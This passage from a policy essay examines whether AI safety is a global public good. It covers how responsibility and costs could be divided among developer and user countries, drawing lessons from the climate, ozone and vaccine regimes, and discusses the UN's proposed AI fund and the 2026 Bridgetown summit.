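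The accord's auditors could make a later agreement easier by reporting how much computing power each company was using to train new models. Rivals would then know sooner when one of them had sped up, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that knowledge helps to sustain restraint. At present the accord does not require auditors to publish their findings.

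## Who is responsible and who pays

Under the White House accord, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Two years earlier, the scientists in Venice had called AI safety a good for the whole world. That description may lead people to treat safety as everyone's job, and the few who create the risk may then do less about it.

### Does a shared good dilute responsibility?

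Blomquist and colleagues raise an objection to their own subject, which is that calling AI safety a global public good could blur who is responsible for it. People often hold the leading developers and their governments responsible, which gives campaigners somebody specific to press. The objection relies on three claims: a few companies and states create most of the risk, the phrase "global public good" implies that everybody should contribute, and those most to blame do less when everybody shares a duty.

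The claim about risk is largely right for accidents and loss of control, because so few companies build frontier AI. The market is just as concentrated. American models received about 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%, according to a RAND analysis cited by Third World Network. The claim is weaker for misuse, because police and banks in every country have to deal with it whatever California does.

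In economics, calling something a public good doesn't imply that everyone should pay for it. The two tests for a public good concern only who benefits. When a factory fits a filter, the whole town gets cleaner air, but it doesn't follow that the town should buy the filter. In politics, people who use the term often also call for everyone to contribute, but they could use it without making that call.

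Psychologists have some evidence for the last claim. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. But none of these students had caused the seizure. An AI developer is more like a driver who has knocked somebody down and is responsible however many people saw it. Naming the responsible party isn't enough, since the accord names each company but no court can enforce it.

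Everyone can share a good even if some have greater duties than others, and some politicians already accept both ideas. In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "a common foundation for AI safety". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, was asked there whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and said that it should.

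The party that pays can also be different from the party that acts. Under the ozone treaty, factories in poorer countries switched chemicals and richer countries paid. If a new AI model can find flaws in hospital software, only the hospitals can install the fixes, but the model's developer or its government could cover the cost.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn that companies may invest less in safety research if they have to share the results. Suppose a safety method costs a company $50 million and saves it $60 million in accidents. If sharing the method would help rivals take $20 million of its business, the company is better off not developing it. A government could solve this by buying the method and publishing it, but taxpayers would then pay for a precaution against a risk the company created.

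### How climate law divided the duty

Climate negotiators had to divide a shared duty among very unequal countries. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising as others had. The 1992 climate convention therefore asked states to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states had to report their emissions and make plans to reduce them, but industrialised countries, named in an annex, were to take the lead. A shorter list of rich countries also had to help the poorer ones pay. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for the industrialised countries only.

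Governments disagreed from the start about why rich countries should do more. One proposed reason was the harm they had already done. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that the global North has used more than three times its share of what the atmosphere can safely absorb, while the poorest tenth of humanity has produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accepted a special role because of its wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that made it liable for damage. A country that accepts liability owes whatever the damage cost and can no longer decide for itself how much to give.

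The lists of countries with binding limits also became outdated. South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia grew rich without acquiring such limits, and China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in the 2000s. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

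Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. Even so, American negotiators insisted at the last minute that rich countries "should", rather than "shall", lead with emissions cuts across their whole economies. Rich countries had also promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they first delivered that amount in 2022, by the OECD's count.

### An AI version

Past harm is a weaker basis for dividing duties over AI than over climate change. Carbon dioxide emitted a century ago still warms the planet, but a withdrawn AI model does no further damage unless copies are still in circulation. It makes more sense to base duties over AI on who is creating danger now and who can afford to reduce it.

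A list based on national income would be a mistake, because China, which has the second-largest group of frontier developers, still counts as a developing country under the climate convention. The five tiers in the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) may be a better starting point. They run from tier 0, where countries have little computing power or expertise, to tier 4, where they develop their own leading models. The report uses the tiers to identify what help countries need, but they could also be used to set what countries owe. Countries move up as their abilities grow, so the list would not stay fixed as the climate annexes did, though some governments might understate their progress to avoid new duties.

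The table shows one way to divide the work.

| | What it would do itself | What it would pay or receive |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Test and license the most capable systems, including those used only inside companies; report incidents abroad | Pay the largest share |
| **China** | The same, with particular attention to models anyone can download | Pay a large share |
| **Other countries with developers** | The same for any system that crosses the danger threshold | Pay according to income |
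| **Countries that only use AI** | Report incidents, keep a contact point open, prosecute misuse, install repairs | Receive money, training and early warnings |

An AI treaty should help poorer countries meet its safety standard, but it should not give them extra time to comply, as the environmental treaties did. Poorer countries had ten extra years to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, and the delay did little harm because the damage built up slowly. If a single AI failure can be a disaster, a dangerous system is just as dangerous when it is built in a poor country.

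The United States would have the heaviest duties in this scheme, but its president has rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. Countries that only use AI have some influence through their markets. At Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued in a video message that developers should have to accept agreed security principles before they can sell in a market. Mottley wanted the power to cut off a company's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

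If Barbados required AI companies to provide a shutdown switch as a condition of selling there, a company could leave the market, since the country has fewer than 300,000 people. It could hardly ignore the same condition from the European Union. The switch would help if a model running a Barbadian port malfunctioned, but not if an agent attacked a Barbadian bank from computers in Texas, which only the company or the American government could shut down.

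### The lesson of the vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many politicians and campaigners called for vaccines to be a global public good. In *The Failed Promise of a ‘Global Public Good’* (2021), Ellen 't Hoen, an expert on access to medicines, described how the idea gave way to vaccine nationalism. About a year into the pandemic, a small group of countries had administered more than 70% of all doses, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines and the Case for a New Global Health Diplomacy*. OpenGlobalRights' *The Moral Test of Vaccine Justice* puts richer countries' share at more than 80% since at least April 2021.

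COVAX, an international scheme for buying vaccines jointly, was supposed to make distribution fairer. *Global vaccine equity demands reparative justice* (2021), published on the LSE Covid 19 Blog, explains that poor countries could get doses for 20% of their people, while rich ones could get enough for 10% to 50%, depending on what they had paid. Rich countries also bought directly from the manufacturers. At one point, according to OpenGlobalRights, schemes meant to make distribution fairer had recently shipped more doses to Britain and Europe than to all of Africa.

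*Global justice and the COVID-19 vaccine* (Saksena, 2021), published as the first vaccine inequalities were appearing, argues that the theory of public goods was the wrong tool. The theory is designed for market failures, in which companies supply too little of something, so its remedy is to supply more. But the harder problem with vaccines was who should get the existing doses, which was a matter of redistribution between unequal countries. Blomquist and colleagues, summarising this criticism, add that the theory can reduce the state to a helper of markets when it could be a provider itself.

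Samuelson's theory can go wrong even when somebody supplies the good. As explained earlier, American safety rules imply that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American. Where incomes are a tenth as high, the same method might give $10,000. Protecting 1,000 Americans from that risk is then worth $100 million, and protecting 5,000 people in the poorer country only $50 million. A planner who adds up what people would pay, as the theory requires, will protect the Americans first. Economists can correct for this by giving a poor person's dollar more weight, but they need a view about justice to decide how much more.

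Persad and Emanuel (2021), in *Can COVID-19 Vaccines Be Global Public Goods?*, object to the label "global public good" itself. They call it "inaccurate and counterproductive", although they regard worldwide access to vaccines as an ethical imperative. A dose is a private good in the economists' sense. James Love draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Use and Abuse of the Phrase "Global Public Good"*, published by Developing Economics. He thinks the strict definition, which hardly anything meets, now hinders the supply of things everybody needs. He prefers to use the phrase in its ordinary sense, for a good to which governments are willing to widen access.

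The vaccine criticism applies only partly to AI. Preventing a global catastrophe protects every country, whereas rich countries could keep vaccines for themselves. But countries can hoard protection against smaller disasters. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. If a developer warned every government on the same day that its new model could hack into banks, most of the poorer governments would have few people able to act on it.

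Safety can also depend on language. allAfrica reports that the UN's scientific panel found AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. According to a Gates Foundation report quoted in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% in Yoruba. A company that tests its safeguards mainly in English may sell the same product in Nigeria without knowing whether those safeguards work there.

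### Whose priorities count as global

Some critics think the language of global goods favors powerful states. Blomquist and colleagues draw on postcolonial studies of climate policy, which describe how rules that seem neutral can impose the same duties on every country, even when some did far more to create the problem. Powerful states may also decide what counts as a global good. A government worried about its rivals will probably focus on military AI or runaway systems, while one whose citizens cannot use AI in their own language may care more about access.

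Many governments have had no say. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Two coalitions of groups from the global South used the dialogue to complain about corporate concentration and unequal access to resources, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, asked for states to control how companies mine their national data and to benefit fairly from its use.

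These criticisms are a good reason to let more countries help define AI safety, but a weaker reason to stop calling it a global public good. Governments that talk about national security or innovation instead can neglect poorer countries just as easily. Saksena accepts that calling something a global public good is useful rhetoric for stressing that everyone needs access to it, and small states have few other ways to put pressure on large ones.

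### Would safety rules slow poorer countries down?

Developing countries worry that safety rules will delay their access to AI or make it more expensive. For example, a ban on releasing the weights of capable models would remove a cheap option for a university that cannot afford to train its own. Licensing fees that a large American company could easily pay could keep a small Kenyan one out of the market.

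An AI catastrophe would reach every country, so all would gain from preventing it, but the same rule can still be good for one country and bad for another. Suppose a rule delays a medical AI system by a year and cuts each person's chance of dying in an AI disaster by 1 in 10,000. On average, the lower risk saves 100 lives per million people in every country. In a rich country with plenty of doctors, the medical system would have saved 20 lives per million in that year, so the rule saves 80 lives per million overall. In a country with few doctors, the system would have saved 200, so with the rule 100 more people per million die than without it.

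These numbers are invented. If the rule cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 instead, both countries should want it. But the poorer country needs to know the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure well. It also has reason to doubt promises that safe AI will eventually make everyone rich. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a country with no part in developing AI or writing its safety rules risks losing the early benefits and its influence over later decisions.

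Careful drafting can reduce the conflict. A clinic in rural Malawi probably doesn't need the most powerful model to read an X-ray, so a rule that covers only frontier systems would affect it much less than one that covers all medical AI. Rich countries could also pay for poorer countries' access to existing systems in return for their support on frontier rules, much as the ozone fund brought China and India into the ozone treaty.

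A country without its own AI experts gets neither safety nor much choice. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Mottley argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a state that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign group, proposes that richer countries help set up AI safety institutes in the global South. Such an institute could check whether a model's safeguards work in local languages and advise its government on which foreign safety rules to accept.

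### Three ways to pay

The money could come from developers, national budgets or an international fund. A compulsory levy on developers fits the principle that those who create a risk should pay for it. AI companies attracted $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to OECD figures quoted by Khaleej Times, so a 1% charge on that investment would have raised about $2.6 billion.

But most of the companies are American, and a levy imposed by other countries can provoke retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. An American levy would avoid this problem, but Congress would probably spend most of the money at home.

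Countries can fund safety work from their national budgets without agreeing with one another. If the United States is like Olson's "privileged" member, it has reason to pay for a great deal of safety research whatever others do, but much less reason to pay for a security team in Barbados. Paying from general taxes also leaves developers' incentives unchanged, so this method is the most open to the dilution objection. It moves the duty from a few companies to millions of taxpayers who had no part in creating the risk.

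An international fund can send money to the places least able to protect themselves, which matters when everyone's safety depends on the least protected place. Health funds show that this can work on a large scale. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, according to the United Nations report, and pays out as countries meet agreed targets. Another scheme sells bonds backed by governments' promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, so that vaccination programmes can spend the money at once. In its first five years, the scheme nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

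These health funds relied largely on governments, but an AI fund may have to rely on donations. The UN report suggests that big technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion, about the size of the American economy, at the lower rate.

The report stresses that the scheme would be "donation-based rather than taxation-based", and cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But the charge is compulsory for passengers in France, which pioneered it. At its rate so far, the charge would take more than 20 years to raise $3 billion. Companies asked for purely voluntary donations also have the usual incentive to let their competitors give instead.

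### The UN's fund for AI

In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The same month, governments asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways of financing such work. *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks the request, marks it as completed. The completed work is the Secretary-General's 2025 report, which proposed that the fund start with $1 billion to $3 billion.

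In February 2026 Guterres told the summit in New Delhi that the target for the fund was $3 billion, or "less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). The comparison holds only for the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). At Bridgetown in late November, he still described it as something he had proposed.

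Even a full fund of $3 billion would be small for its task. Divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN considers especially vulnerable, it would give each about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years. That could pay for training and some computing time, but not for a large data centre. Some of the money would help officials write better rules, but most would pay for access to AI rather than protection from it, mainly through skills, data, computing power and national AI strategies. A government worried about AI-assisted attacks on its power grid would also need money from elsewhere.

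Other parts of the plan have advanced further. A UN-supported network for sharing AI expertise now has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A separate UN fund for digital cooperation, launched in 2023, planned to support the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue in 2026 (Digital Cooperation Fund, 2026).

The Bridgetown summit urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the global South, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres also asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor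 a regulation, so it would not oblige anyone to pay. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to find donors for the fund.
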